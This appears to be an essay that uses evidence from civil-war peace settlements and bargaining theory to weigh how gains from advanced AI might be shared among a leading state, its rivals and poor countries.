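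Suppose citizens receive a secure 20 a year under a democracy, and a new ruler offers them 25 but may stop paying once he no longer fears resistance. If they think there is a 30% chance each year that he will stop for good, and they value next year's income at 0.9 of this year's, his offer is worth about 68 to them in total, while the democracy's payments are worth 200. Citizens who understood this would resist if they could, but the ruler only needs to keep them quiet until resistance is hopeless.

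The ruler's payments may still do a lot of good. Whatever his motives, they can help families eat and see a doctor, and fewer people may die if the population submits peacefully than if it revolts and fails. But the payments don't help prevent him from seizing power, and planning them in advance may make it easier for him to do so.

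## Evidence from peace settlements and resource revenue deals

When a civil war ends in a negotiated deal, the rebels usually have to disarm, and the government can then break its promises at little risk. A laggard in AI faces much the same problem when the leader is about to become dominant. Governments and rebels have tried to solve this problem in civil wars by sharing oil revenue, political office, territory or control of the army, and their settlements provide some evidence about which kinds of sharing keep the peace.

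### What the statistical studies found

Negotiated peace often breaks down. Of 216 peace agreements signed between 1975 and 2011, only 58% stopped the violence for at least five years, according to a study cited in Kane's *Peace Agreement Provisions and the Durability of Peace* (2019).

Hartzell and Hoddie (2003), in *Institutionalizing Peace*, examined 38 civil wars that ended through negotiation between 1945 and 1998. They recorded whether each settlement shared political, territorial, military and economic power. They used survival analysis to estimate how power sharing was related to how long peace lasted, including in cases where it had not yet broken down. Peace was more likely to last when a settlement shared more of these four kinds of power.

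Kane reports that in 2005 Hartzell and Hoddie separated the four kinds of sharing and found that peace lasted longer when a settlement shared territory or military force. They found no such effect for political office or economic resources, so this evidence does not show that sharing money helps. The results fit the earlier argument that power is harder to take back than money.

In *Sharing the Wealth*, Binningsbø and Rustad (2012) examined wealth sharing in more detail, and across more periods of peace, than earlier studies. They looked at the sharing of resource revenue, joint decisions about natural resources, and land reform. Governments were more likely to adopt these measures after wars over natural resources, but the study did not find that the measures made peace last. Binningsbø and Rustad suggest that other factors may matter more, or that governments designed and carried out the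 measures badly.

None of these studies found that economic provisions help on their own. They can't rule out a moderate benefit, because 38 settlements are too few to detect one reliably. Many governments also never did what they had promised. Environmental Peacebuilding's *How Do Peace Agreements Treat Natural Resources?* identifies ten accords with terms on managing natural resources and describes implementation of most of them as "minimal" at best.

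Money can also restart a war. Bell (2018) warns in *Economic Power-sharing, Conflict Resolution and Development in Peace Negotiations and Agreements* that money can pay for weapons and encourage new groups to fight for a share. In Sierra Leone, a 1999 agreement offered the rebel leader Foday Sankoh the chairmanship of the commission that oversaw gold and diamonds. His forces took hundreds of UN peacekeepers hostage the following year.

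More recent research has focused on political institutions. *Power Sharing, Protection, and Peace* (Gates, Graham and colleagues, 2016) found that only institutions that restrain rulers, such as independent courts, reduced civil war. *Why Some Power-Sharing Governments Sustain Peace* (Raffoul, 2026) compared coalitions of ethnic groups and found that peace lasted longest where most parties were multi-ethnic. Coalitions of moderates that shut out hardliners were the least stable, because the hardliners could still threaten them from outside.

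### Hard cases and easy cases

All these comparisons can mislead, because governments don't share at random. Suppose that without sharing, war resumes in 60% of hard cases and 20% of easy ones, and that sharing cuts both risks by a quarter, to 45% and 15%. If governments share only in hard cases, war resumes in 45% of the cases with sharing and 20% of those without, so sharing looks harmful. If they share only in easy cases, the figures are 15% and 60%, and sharing looks far more effective than it is.

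Binningsbø and Rustad may therefore have underestimated the benefit of sharing wealth, since the wars that lead to sharing may be unusually hard to settle. Hartzell and Hoddie's result could be too favourable, because enemies who are already tired of fighting can agree on more.

Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, studied civil wars from 1940 to 1990 and found that negotiations always succeeded if an outside power agreed to enforce the terms, and usually failed otherwise. The same doubt applies here, because outsiders might offer guarantees only when they expect peace to hold. But Walter later examined the 17 wars in which the parties had negotiated and found that they carried out their agreements in step with the arrival and departure of foreign troops, which suggests that the troops made a difference.

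Researchers can also look for something that made sharing more likely for reasons unrelated to the expected risk of war. In 2015 Lars-Erik Cederman and colleagues used a difference between colonial empires: French rulers relied on regional self-government much less than British ones did. They found that regional autonomy prevented conflict better than simple comparisons suggested. It worked best where the group had not already fought the government, and after a war it helped mainly when the group also had a place in the central government. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* likewise concludes that sharing office works much better than its reputation suggests.

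The largest recent study, *Peace treaties' environmental provisions and conflict recurrence* (Böhmelt and Bakaki, 2026), covers 1,258 agreements signed between 1990 and 2020, of which 115 mentioned the environment in some way. In one model, the predicted risk of renewed conflict was 6.7% without an environmental clause and 2.7% with one. The estimate depends heavily on the correction for selection. When Böhmelt and Bakaki modelled why negotiators include these clauses, the estimated reduction rose from 4 to about 10 percentage points.

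A reduction that large is hard to believe. Only 85 of the 1,258 agreements failed, so it implies that at least a third of the agreements with environmental clauses would have failed without them. A clause counts as environmental even if it only mentions food security or epidemics. These clauses may also be more common in thorough agreements, and they are in any case a poor guide to revenue sharing.

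### Inequality between ethnic groups

Sharing might also prevent wars by removing a grievance. Cederman, Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Halvard Buhaug argue in *Inequality, Grievances, and Civil War* (2013) that earlier research missed the link between grievances and civil war because it measured inequality among individuals. A country with a modest gap between rich and poor people may still have one ethnic group that is much poorer than the rest.

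Cederman, Gleditsch and Nils Weidmann estimated each group's income from maps of where it lived and how much each area produced. They measured inequality by squaring the natural logarithm of the ratio of the group's income to the national average. A group with half the average income and one with twice the average both score 0.48, while a group with a quarter of the average scores 1.92. Groups much richer or poorer than average were more likely to fight the government.

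As in Roessler's study of Africa, groups with no place in national government were also more likely to rebel, especially if they had recently lost power. This finding has held up more consistently than the one about income. It suggests that money alone may not satisfy a group that has no say in how it is governed.

Using household surveys from 55 developing countries, Gudrun Østby estimated that countries where the gap in household assets between ethnic groups was near the top of the range had about three times the average country's risk of conflict. If the average risk is 1% a year, a country with such a gap still has a 97% chance of avoiding a new conflict that year.

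### Sudan: half of the southern oil revenue

Natural resources appear in 128 of the 531 partial and comprehensive peace agreements signed between 1990 and 2025, according to PeaceRep, a research consortium. The environmental organisation Forest Trends lists South Sudan, Aceh and Iraqi Kurdistan among the places where sharing revenue from natural resources helped to end or reduce conflict.

Sudan's Comprehensive Peace Agreement of 2005 ended a 22-year war between the government in Khartoum and rebels in the south. At least 2% of oil revenue went to the oil-producing states, and some went into a reserve against falling prices. The new southern government received half of the remaining revenue from southern wells. It could also keep its own army, and southerners would vote on independence after six years.

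Khartoum collected the money and passed on the south's half, which provided almost all of the southern government's income. The two sides had equal numbers on a petroleum commission, and southern representatives could read existing contracts. But the south still relied on Khartoum's production figures. In 2009 the campaign group Global Witness found that Khartoum's figures for several oilfields were 9% to 26% lower than those of the Chinese company that ran the fields.

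In October 2007 southern ministers walked out of the national government over several alleged breaches, including a lack of openness about oil. They returned in December. The two armies clashed at times but did not return to full-scale war during the six years.

The revenue deal ended when South Sudan became independent in July 2011. The new country had about three-quarters of the oil, but its only pipelines ran through Sudan. Sudan demanded more than $30 a barrel to use them and seized some of the oil as payment. In January 2012 South Sudan stopped production, giving up nearly all its income to deprive Sudan of the oil. The two countries fought along the border that spring and agreed on much lower fees in September.

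Groups outside the agreement also kept fighting. War in Darfur, in western Sudan, continued throughout, and South Sudan fell into civil war in December 2013. *Peace for our time* observes that power sharing often prevents large-scale fighting between the signatories, but that new rebellions followed such deals in Sudan and several other countries.

### Aceh: the same share, offered twice

Money alone did not end the conflict in the Indonesian province of Aceh. In 2001 Indonesia passed a law giving the province 70% of the revenue from Aceh's oil and gas for eight years. The rebel Free Aceh Movement, which had not negotiated the law, kept fighting, and in 2003 the government imposed martial law.

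The two sides signed a peace agreement in Helsinki in August 2005. It also gave Aceh 70% of oil and gas revenue, but with no time limit. It added an amnesty, the right to form local political parties, and the withdrawal of thousands of soldiers and police. The rebels agreed to disband 3,000 fighters and hand over 840 weapons. Monitors from Europe and South-East Asia watched both sides and could settle disputes.

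The national government continued to collect the revenue. It promised to let outside auditors check how much it collected and how it divided the money, and to have them report to the head of Aceh's government. It also added a grant from the national budget, to run from 2008 to 2027. The grant soon mattered more than the oil and gas revenue, because the province's main gas field was running out. The national government kept paying, and the war has not resumed.

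The political terms probably made much of the difference. They let former rebels compete for power without weapons, and one of them won the governorship in 2006. But other things had changed since 2001. The army had weakened the rebels, Indonesia had a new president, and the tsunami of December 2004 had killed well over 100,000 people in Aceh. The gas was also running out, so offering a generous share of the revenue would cost Jakarta less.

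### Nigeria: paying governments, then fighters

Nigeria's 1999 constitution reserves at least 13% of natural resource revenue for the states where the resources are extracted. The federal government collects the oil money through its own agencies and the state oil company, and divides it every month. An official transparency body has commissioned independent audits since 2004 but has often published them years late.

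Payments under this derivation rule went to state governments in the Niger Delta, where several governors stole public money. The payments did not prevent an uprising. From 2006, militants blew up pipelines and kidnapped oil workers, at times cutting the country's oil output by a quarter or more.

In 2009 Nigeria's government offered militants in the Niger Delta an amnesty, training and a monthly payment of 65,000 naira, then worth about $430. More than 20,000 people signed up, and the programme later grew to 30,000. Attacks fell and oil production recovered. The government also paid companies linked to former commanders to guard pipelines.

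After the oil price collapsed, President Muhammadu Buhari sharply cut the amnesty budget in 2016 and ended the pipeline contracts. A new group, the Niger Delta Avengers, began bombing oil facilities, and production fell to its lowest level in about two decades. The government reopened talks and restored funding, and the attacks faded. The cuts were probably not the only cause of the attacks, since prosecutors had also begun pursuing a powerful former commander. Still, the government had taught people in the delta that damaging pipelines could bring in money.

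### Iraqi Kurdistan: two sellers and one budget

Under Iraq's 2005 constitution, oil belongs to all Iraqis, and the federal government must distribute revenue from existing fields fairly, according to population. The constitution also let the Kurdistan region keep its own security forces. In practice, Baghdad collected most of the oil revenue and allotted the region 17% of what remained in the federal budget after shared expenses.

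The constitution provided for a commission, including regional experts, to check how Baghdad divided its revenue, but parliament did not pass a law creating it until 2017. Meanwhile, the Kurdish government signed its own contracts with oil companies. Kurdish officials said they received less than 17%, and Baghdad accused them of hiding income from their own sales.

In early 2014 Baghdad stopped most payments because the region was preparing to export oil independently through Turkey. The region exported the oil anyway, and its forces took the oil city of Kirkuk during the war against Islamic State. A deal in December 2014 to exchange oil for budget payments collapsed within a year. In September 2017 the Kurds voted for independence. Iraqi forces retook Kirkuk the next month. The clashes killed dozens of people but did not become a wider war. Baghdad then cut the region's share of the budget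 to 12.67%.

An international tribunal later ruled against Turkey for allowing the exports, and the pipeline closed in March 2023. Baghdad was still using money as leverage in 2025, when it withheld funds for the region's public salaries. The pipeline reopened in September of that year under a deal that sent the region's exports through Iraq's national marketing company.

### When sharing held

| Deal | Outside guarantor | Force left to the receiving side | Whether fighting returned |
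|---|---|---|---|
| Sudan | UN mission of up to 10,000 troops | A separate army | Clashes during the deal, and border fighting after it ended |
| Aceh | Foreign monitors for 15 months | None officially | No |
| Niger Delta | None | Fighters could easily rearm | Yes, after the government cut payments |
| Iraqi Kurdistan | None formally, though the United States had influence over both sides | The region's own forces | Briefly, in 2017 |

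All four deals relied on a visible source of revenue, so they can't show whether sharing would work without one. Sudan's disputed figures suggest it would be harder, since the parties could not even agree on how many barrels they had produced.

Independent accounts of resource revenue would have helped in Sudan and Iraq, where each side suspected the other of cheating. Kane cites a study of 51 civil war agreements in which war was less likely to resume when outsiders monitored the parties, especially if the monitors could verify what each side reported about its forces. Negotiators often neglect such accounts. Bell counted 116 agreements between 1990 and 2016 that mention economic power sharing, and only 31 of them also mention corruption.

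The evidence for outside guarantors is stronger, because several statistical studies besides Walter's found that they help. Letting the receiving side keep its own forces gave southern Sudan and Kurdistan some protection when the other side broke its promises, but it also gave them the means to fight over territory. Aceh shows that rebels can sometimes disarm safely. Its rebels had foreign monitors at first and held elected office later, so they did not depend on Jakarta's goodwill alone.

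### How far AI resembles oil

Oil passes through a pipe at a known place, and each barrel has a market price. AI income is much harder to trace to one country or one product. Negotiators could instead base payments on something physical, such as the use of AI chips. Suppose a leader in AI pays $1 to a shared fund for every hour that it runs a chip. If an hour's use earns $5, the fund receives a fifth of the income. If better software raises the earnings to $50, the fund receives only a fiftieth. Inspectors could still count the chips, but the parties would have to keep renegotiating the rate.

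The location of the oil also gave the receiving side power. Southern Sudan and Kurdistan had their own wells, and militants in the Niger Delta could reach the pipelines. A state behind in AI may be able to withhold something the leader needs, such as China's refined rare earths. Withholding a resource can hurt the state that does it as much as its target, as South Sudan found when it halted oil production in 2012.

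Many parties to civil wars make peace after learning that neither side can win. Sudan's war had lasted 22 years when the two sides made peace, and Aceh's almost 30. AI rivals have had no such contest, so each may still expect to win and demand too much. However, they have fewer deaths to forgive, and neither has to disarm while facing an enemy. The finding that regional autonomy works best when granted before any fighting is a reason to offer shares of AI's benefits early.

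A larger difference is that AI could shift the balance of power further and faster than in these cases. Baghdad was losing territory in 2014 when it agreed to restore the Kurds' 17% share of the federal budget. After it recovered its strength, it cut that share by about a quarter, even though the Kurds still had an army and oilfields. AI could also make breaking a deal more tempting over time. Jakarta had less to gain by breaking its promise as Aceh's gas ran out, whereas a leader in AI would save more each year by refusing to share.

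No one could guarantee a deal between the United States and China as foreign monitors did in Aceh, because no outside force could make either country pay. Smaller countries that control parts of the chip supply chain could apply some pressure, but only while the country leading in AI still needed them.

The settlements are a better guide to deals whose terms someone can enforce, such as a bargain between an AI company and its own government. They offer little evidence about a dividend for ordinary citizens, because Bell found no peace agreement that used resource wealth to pay cash directly to local people.

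## Shares for those who can threaten and shares for those in need

Peace settlements mostly reward people who could restart the fighting. Nigeria's amnesty programme in the Niger Delta paid men who had blown up pipelines but gave nothing to farmers and fishermen whose land and water had been ruined by oil spills. If governments shared AI's benefits only to keep the peace, the money would likewise go mostly to people who could cause conflict. Anyone who thinks people have a claim to a share, or wants to relieve poverty, would start with the farmers and fishermen.

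### Five ways to divide the same gains

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that two rational parties dividing a gain would choose the division that maximises the product of what each gets beyond its disagreement point, which is what it would have without a deal. Suppose AI can produce 100. Without a deal the leader would end up with 40 and its rival with 30, and racing and sabotage would waste the other 30. Under Nash's rule the leader gets 55 and the rival 45, so each gains 15 and the product is 225. An equal split would give them gains of 10 and 20, with a product of 200. The leader gets more than its rival only because it would do better if the talks failed.

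A poor country that can neither build advanced AI nor damage anyone's data centres gets nothing, because the other two don't need its consent. If they did need it, perhaps because the country had the only mine for some essential mineral, the three would split the 30 that a deal saves. The poor country would get 10, even though its people's needs would be the same.

Rules based on need or equality also depend on each country's population and how poor its people are. Suppose the leader has 300 million people, the rival 500 million and the poor country 200 million. Before any gains from AI, every hundred million people have a combined income of 60 in the leader, 20 in the rival and 5 in the poor country.

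| Rule | Leader | Rival | Poor country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash's rule | 55 | 45 | 0 |
| Nash's rule if the poor country must also consent | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| The same amount for every person | 30 | 50 | 20 |
| The worst off first | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| As much for the poor country as both powers would accept | 40 | 30 | 30 |

If the worst off come first, the first 30 goes to bringing people in the poor country up to the rival's level. The two countries' 700 million people then share the remaining 70 equally.

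The leader would reject an equal share for every person, because it would get only 30 and it can get 40 without a deal. A fair scheme helps nobody if the powerful reject it, which is the best practical argument for letting bargaining power decide. But the poor country can still get a share, because the leader and its rival could give it nearly all of the 30 that a deal saves and do slightly better than they would without one.

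Distrust reduces what they can give away. If the rival thinks there is only an 80% chance that the leader will pay, it needs a promise of 37.5 instead of 30, which leaves at most 22.5 for the poor country.

### Why rewarding threats is a problem

The philosopher John Rawls wrote in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that "to each according to his threat advantage" is not a conception of justice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism* explains, a theory that derives morality from agreement can end up with this principle if it doesn't limit the positions from which people start bargaining. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, cites a later book in which Rawls says that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages that build up in any society over time, because past accidents shouldn't decide the rules for the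 future.

The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite imagined a pianist and a trumpeter who live in neighbouring flats and can practise only at the same hour. He gave the trumpeter more evenings because the trumpeter has less to lose if they can't agree. The trumpeter would rather both play at once than neither play, while the pianist would prefer silence. A government that would suffer less than its rival from mutual sabotage has the same undeserved advantage.

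The political theorist Brian Barry's *Theories of Justice* (1989) distinguishes two ideas of justice. In the first, which he calls justice as mutual advantage, justice consists of limits on self-interest that leave everyone better off. In the second, justice requires impartiality. Cross's *A Theory of Impartial Justice* (2001) describes the test of impartiality that Barry later adopted from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. People who know their own circumstances, but want rules that others could also accept, look for rules that nobody could reasonably reject. A poor country could reasonably reject a rule that gives it nothing because it can't do any damage.

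Barry's point also applies to deals that everyone signs willingly. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/ Justice 128* summarises his view that an agreement can be stable, benefit both sides and still be unjust, because the weaker side may accept it only for lack of a better option. For example, a country without doctors might gladly trade the only deposit of a vital mineral for a cheap medical chatbot.

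Giving people larger shares for being dangerous also encourages them to become dangerous. Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, extended his bargaining theory to cases involving threats. Suppose two equal rivals are dividing 100, a war would destroy a fifth of it, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending on arms. If each gets what it could expect from war plus half of what peace saves, each spends 20 on arms. Each still receives 50, which leaves 30 after arms spending. If they followed a custom that made the division only half as sensitive to military strength, each would spend 10 and end up with 40.

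They couldn't ignore strength altogether. If neither side had any weapons, one could buy a few, win a war for certain and take 80.

In *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002) found the same pattern in a fuller model, where each side divides its labour between weapons and useful production before they bargain over land. They compared three ways of dividing the land. When the two sides are alike, both do worst if they split the gains from peace equally, because a side that arms keeps the benefit of a stronger threat while both bear the burden of arming. Both do best if each gives up the same amount from the best result it could have hoped for. When the two sides are very different, no rule is best for both. Anbarci and colleagues conclude that norms against making threats can save real resources even when everybody arms.

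Trade can make the choice of rule matter more. According to *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, Nash's rule always leads to some arming, but if the gains from trade are large, at least one of the other rules can keep the peace without any weapons. That is encouraging if AI makes cooperation much more valuable, although the model covers disputed resources, not a technology that could make one side dominant.

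Poor countries would face the same incentive to arm. Suppose the poor country in the example spends 4 on hackers who could destroy 20 of the leader's gains. If it and the leader equally split the 20 that an agreement would save, the poor country receives 10 and makes a profit of 6, which other countries would notice.

A share for harmless countries could prevent this. If the poor country already received 7 and would forfeit it by hiring the hackers, hiring them would leave it 1 worse off. Negotiators could also base shares on what each country could do on some past date, so that no country gained by arming later. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar cutoff date. It recognises countries as nuclear-weapon states only if they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967, so India did not gain that status with its test in 1974.

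### Gauthier's defence of bargaining

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) is the best-known modern defence of deriving morality from bargaining. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contemporary Approaches to the Social Contract* quotes him challenging other theories by asking what use a theory of morals could be unless each person's own reason endorses the duties it recommends. A scheme that left the leader worse off than no deal would fail this test, even if it looked fair.

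Gauthier's parties measure each concession as a fraction of the most they could have gained, and choose the division that keeps the largest concession as small as possible. In the example with 100 to divide, the leader and the rival could each have gained at most 30, so each concedes 15 and they again get 55 and 45. In 2013 Gauthier stopped treating morality as a bargaining problem and proposed a different rule, which maximises the smallest proportion of its possible gain that any party receives and gives the same result in this example.

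Even Gauthier, the leading defender of bargaining, would not endorse a division that simply buys off whoever could do the most damage. He does not let anyone bargain from a position they reached by making others worse off. Suppose the rival's disagreement point is 30 only because it would sabotage the leader's project, and that without sabotage the leader would get 60 and the rival 10. Under Gauthier's rule, the parties would bargain from 60 and 10 and reach 75 and 25. A leader trying to prevent an attack can't insist on these terms, because the rival can still get 30 by refusing them. The leader's 60 might not pass Gauthier's test either, if the leader got ahead by cutting off its rival's supply of chips.

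His theory excludes people who have nothing to offer. *Distributive Justice* describes the view he shares with Thomas Hobbes, that we owe justice only to people with whom we interact to mutual benefit. If AI can do all the work that people in a poor country once did for foreign customers, the leader may no longer gain anything by dealing with them. On this view, the leader would then owe them nothing as a matter of justice, just when they most needed help. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject the theory.

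Barry also thought that justice as mutual advantage would be unstable, because self-interested people will cheat whenever they expect to get away with it. Gauthier replied that people do better in the long run if others trust them, and that the surest way to seem trustworthy is to be trustworthy. Cross thinks it is still an open question which of them is right. Gauthier may well be right about people who have to keep working together. But a state that AI had made dominant would need others' trust much less, so Barry's worry is more serious in that case.

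### If peace did not depend on sharing

Suppose one state gains a lead so large that nobody could ever threaten it, and it has no wish to harm anyone. It can keep all 100 without a deal and everyone else's disagreement point is 0, so there is nothing to bargain over. Arguments for sharing that rely on preventing races, sabotage or attacks would not apply.

People abroad would still be poor. They would also have as strong a claim to a share as before, based on the risks they bore and the data they produced, even though they could no longer enforce it. A libertarian such as Robert Nozick would reply that the monopolist owes nobody a share if it acquired its wealth without force, theft or fraud. That reply is less convincing if the monopolist built the technology by exposing billions of people to a danger they never agreed to.

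Those who think the monopolist should share disagree about what it should aim for. Suppose its own people and everyone else form two groups of equal size, and it can choose between three plans:

| Plan | Average income of its own people | Average income of everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 30 | 20 |
| C | 80 | 15 |

People who value equality for its own sake think plan A is better than the other plans in one way. Few of them would choose it, because everyone is poorer than under plan B. But they would still want to narrow the gap in plan B if they could do so without much loss.

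People who give priority to the worst off don't think the gap matters in itself. Rawls's difference principle requires inequalities of income and wealth to benefit the least advantaged as much as possible, which means choosing plan B. Someone who gives the poor extra weight but not absolute priority might prefer plan C, which gives one group 5 less than plan B does and the other group 50 more.

Others want everyone to have enough. If people need 12, plans B and C are both acceptable, but if they need 18, only plan B is. Rawls thought the strongest rival to his principle was one that maximises average welfare while guaranteeing everyone a minimum. Under that rival principle, with a minimum of 12, plan C would be best.

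Rawls meant the difference principle for the institutions of a single society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he argued that richer peoples have a duty to help poorer ones only until they can sustain decent institutions. Plan C might be acceptable on this view. Charles Beitz and Thomas Pogge have argued that Rawls's reasoning about a single society should apply to the whole world, since the country someone is born in is as much a matter of luck as the family they are born into.

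All three plans leave everyone else dependent on the monopolist's goodwill. Philip Pettit and other philosophers in the republican tradition regard this as wrong even if the monopolist never abuses its position, much as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. They would want other countries to have some control over the monopolist as well as an income. The intrinsic case can therefore support power sharing too, even where there is no danger of war.

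### Whether people keep fair deals longer

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls contrasts a mere truce with stability "for the right reasons". His example of a truce is toleration between Catholics and Protestants in the sixteenth century. Each side believed that a ruler should enforce the true religion, so it tolerated the other only while neither could win. People who accept the terms of an agreement as fair have a reason to keep them even after they grow stronger.

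AI could upset the balance of power within a few years, so a deal that relied only on that balance would be fragile. But Rawls was describing citizens who grow up under just institutions and come to value them. The United States and China share no such institutions, and they would probably disagree about which terms were fair. His account is more plausible within a country. The evidence that ethnic groups much poorer than others in their country are more likely to rebel also fits the idea that people resist arrangements they consider unfair, though they may have other reasons too.

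Economists use the ultimatum game to study how much people will give up to avoid being treated unfairly. One player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept one dollar out of a hundred, and a proposer who knew this would offer no more. A meta-analysis of 75 results from 37 papers by Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen (2004) found that proposers offer 40% on average and that responders reject 16% of offers. *Evolution and the ultimatum game* (2026) notes that studies across different societies have consistently failed to find the behaviour that pure self-interest would produce.

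Even a selfish proposer may make a generous offer for fear of rejection. The dictator game removes that fear by giving the second player no choice. According to a 2011 meta-analysis by Christoph Engel, first players still give away about 28% on average, but 36% give nothing. Comparing the two games suggests that the power to refuse raises the average share by about 12 percentage points. Since many people share even when the other player can't refuse, a peaceful monopolist might too, although rich countries' record on foreign aid suggests that governments are much less generous than these players.

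Oosterbeek and colleagues found that when there is more money to divide, proposers offer a smaller share and responders reject offers less often. Andersen et al., in *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games* (2011), used an experimental design that produced many low offers and raised the stakes much further than earlier studies had. At the highest stakes, only one of 24 responders rejected the offer. The sample is small enough that a true rejection rate of 20% could produce a similar result, but the finding suggests that few people will turn down a very large sum because someone else is getting more.

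A laggard offered 5% of an enormous gain might accept for the same reason. But the head of a government who rejects a deal gives up mostly other people's money, and may gain support at home by refusing to be humiliated. If rejection leads to war, even a moderate chance of it can justify a larger offer. Suppose a selfish proposer has 100 to divide and is sure that the other side would accept half. It would do better to offer 20 unless it thought the chance of that offer being rejected was above 37.5%. If rejection would also start a war that costs the proposer 100, offering half is better once that chance is above about 17%.

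There is little direct evidence about governments. *A bargaining experiment on heterogeneity and side deals in climate negotiations* comes closer than most studies. Six players each represent a country and negotiate how much of its emissions, and therefore its wealth, each can keep. If they fail to agree after eight rounds, each keeps a tenth of what it started with. But each player decides alone, with no generals, voters or party rivals to satisfy. Ciampaglia, Lozano and Helbing (2014) also remark in *Power and Fairness in a Generalized Ultimatum Game* that surprisingly little is known about how bargaining power affects people's preferences about fairness, which is what matters most when a dominant state makes an offer to a weak one.

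### Spending a limited budget

Some policies serve both stability and fairness. Broad ownership of AI companies, for example, spreads the profits and gives governments and citizens something to lose from sabotage or a power grab. But if people have to buy the shares, most will go to the rich, as the high Gini coefficient for worldwide share ownership shows. Giving every person an equal number of shares that they can't sell for some years would be fairer, and more people would keep a stake in the existing order.

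Early guarantees are another point of agreement. Rawls asks which principles people would choose behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing their own place in society. Two governments that don't know which of them will win the race are in a slightly similar position, so they have selfish reasons to agree on decent terms for the loser. The poorest countries already know they won't win. A deal in which the likely winners insure one another could leave those countries out completely, unless someone insists on including them.

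A minimum income for everyone might be the easiest addition. In the first example, suppose the minimum is an income of 15 for every hundred million people. Bringing the poor country up to that level would take 20, which is less than the 30 the deal saves. The leader could still have 45 and the rival 35, each 5 more than it would get without a deal. Dividing income equally among all people would also give the poor country 20, but the leader would reject that division.

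The two aims conflict when both draw on the same fixed sum of money. The $488 billion in the Windfall Clause example would hardly sway a great power. But it would give about $700 to each of the nearly 700 million people who, according to Dennis and colleagues, live in extreme poverty.

Payments to a rival may do nothing until they are large enough to change its decision. In the earlier example without growth, the laggard attacked unless it could count on 39% of later value, so guaranteeing it half that share would not have prevented the war. Help for poor people, by contrast, is useful from the first dollar. When a budget is far too small to change a rival's decision, there is a good case for spending it on those in need.

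Sometimes even people who care only about the poor should want to pay the rival first. Suppose a payment would cut the chance of war by one percentage point, and the war would kill 500 million people. The payment would save 5 million lives on average. If the same money spent on clinics would save 3 million, the payment would be better. If the payment cut the risk by only half a point, it would save 2.5 million lives and the clinics would be better. Nobody can estimate a payment's effect on the risk of war that precisely, so a government can easily claim that whatever it wants to spend on its rivals or allies is also best for the poor. The estimate should also count the harm from teaching other countries that they can get money by making threats.

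### Which reasons governments and companies give

When Dennis and colleagues surveyed the debate in January 2025, institutions that called for sharing often had different reasons. The UN's advisory body on AI appealed to sustainable development and self-determination. Trump administration officials wanted to promote American AI abroad to counter adversaries' influence in emerging markets. That goal is a reason to share with countries that might otherwise choose a Chinese supplier, which are not always the poorest.

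OpenAI's charter lists "broadly distributed benefits" as its first principle, and Google DeepMind's mission includes ensuring that AI "benefits everyone". This language is closer to the intrinsic case for sharing, or to altruism, than to a bargain with rivals. Neither phrase commits the company to giving any particular person or country a share.

*The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* (Wiaterek and Snoeij, 2025) describes what is wanted by the Global Majority, the countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and other regions where most people live. These countries emphasise sovereignty and control over AI for their own development. The word "sharing" can suggest dependence on a donor, and "benefits" can hide that some of the profits come from resources taken from the recipients. There is a precedent in medical research, where poorer countries have supplied genetic material for studies in richer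 ones but, despite several international agreements, have usually not received the resulting products, such as those for use in a pandemic.

Wiaterek and Snoeij think fairness between countries is a worthy aim but one that "barely influences decision-making", so they look for countries that could demand better terms. India is their main example because it is the largest open market for the big technology companies and was OpenAI's second-largest market when they wrote. India might use that position to ask for access to the most capable systems and the means to develop its own.

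In terms of Nash's rule, nobody needs India's consent now, but this would make it valuable. India wouldn't have to threaten to damage anything. Poorer countries with small markets can't do this alone, so they would do better to negotiate together with India. But the leading companies would have a reason to offer India a separate deal, because it would cost them much less than satisfying the whole group.
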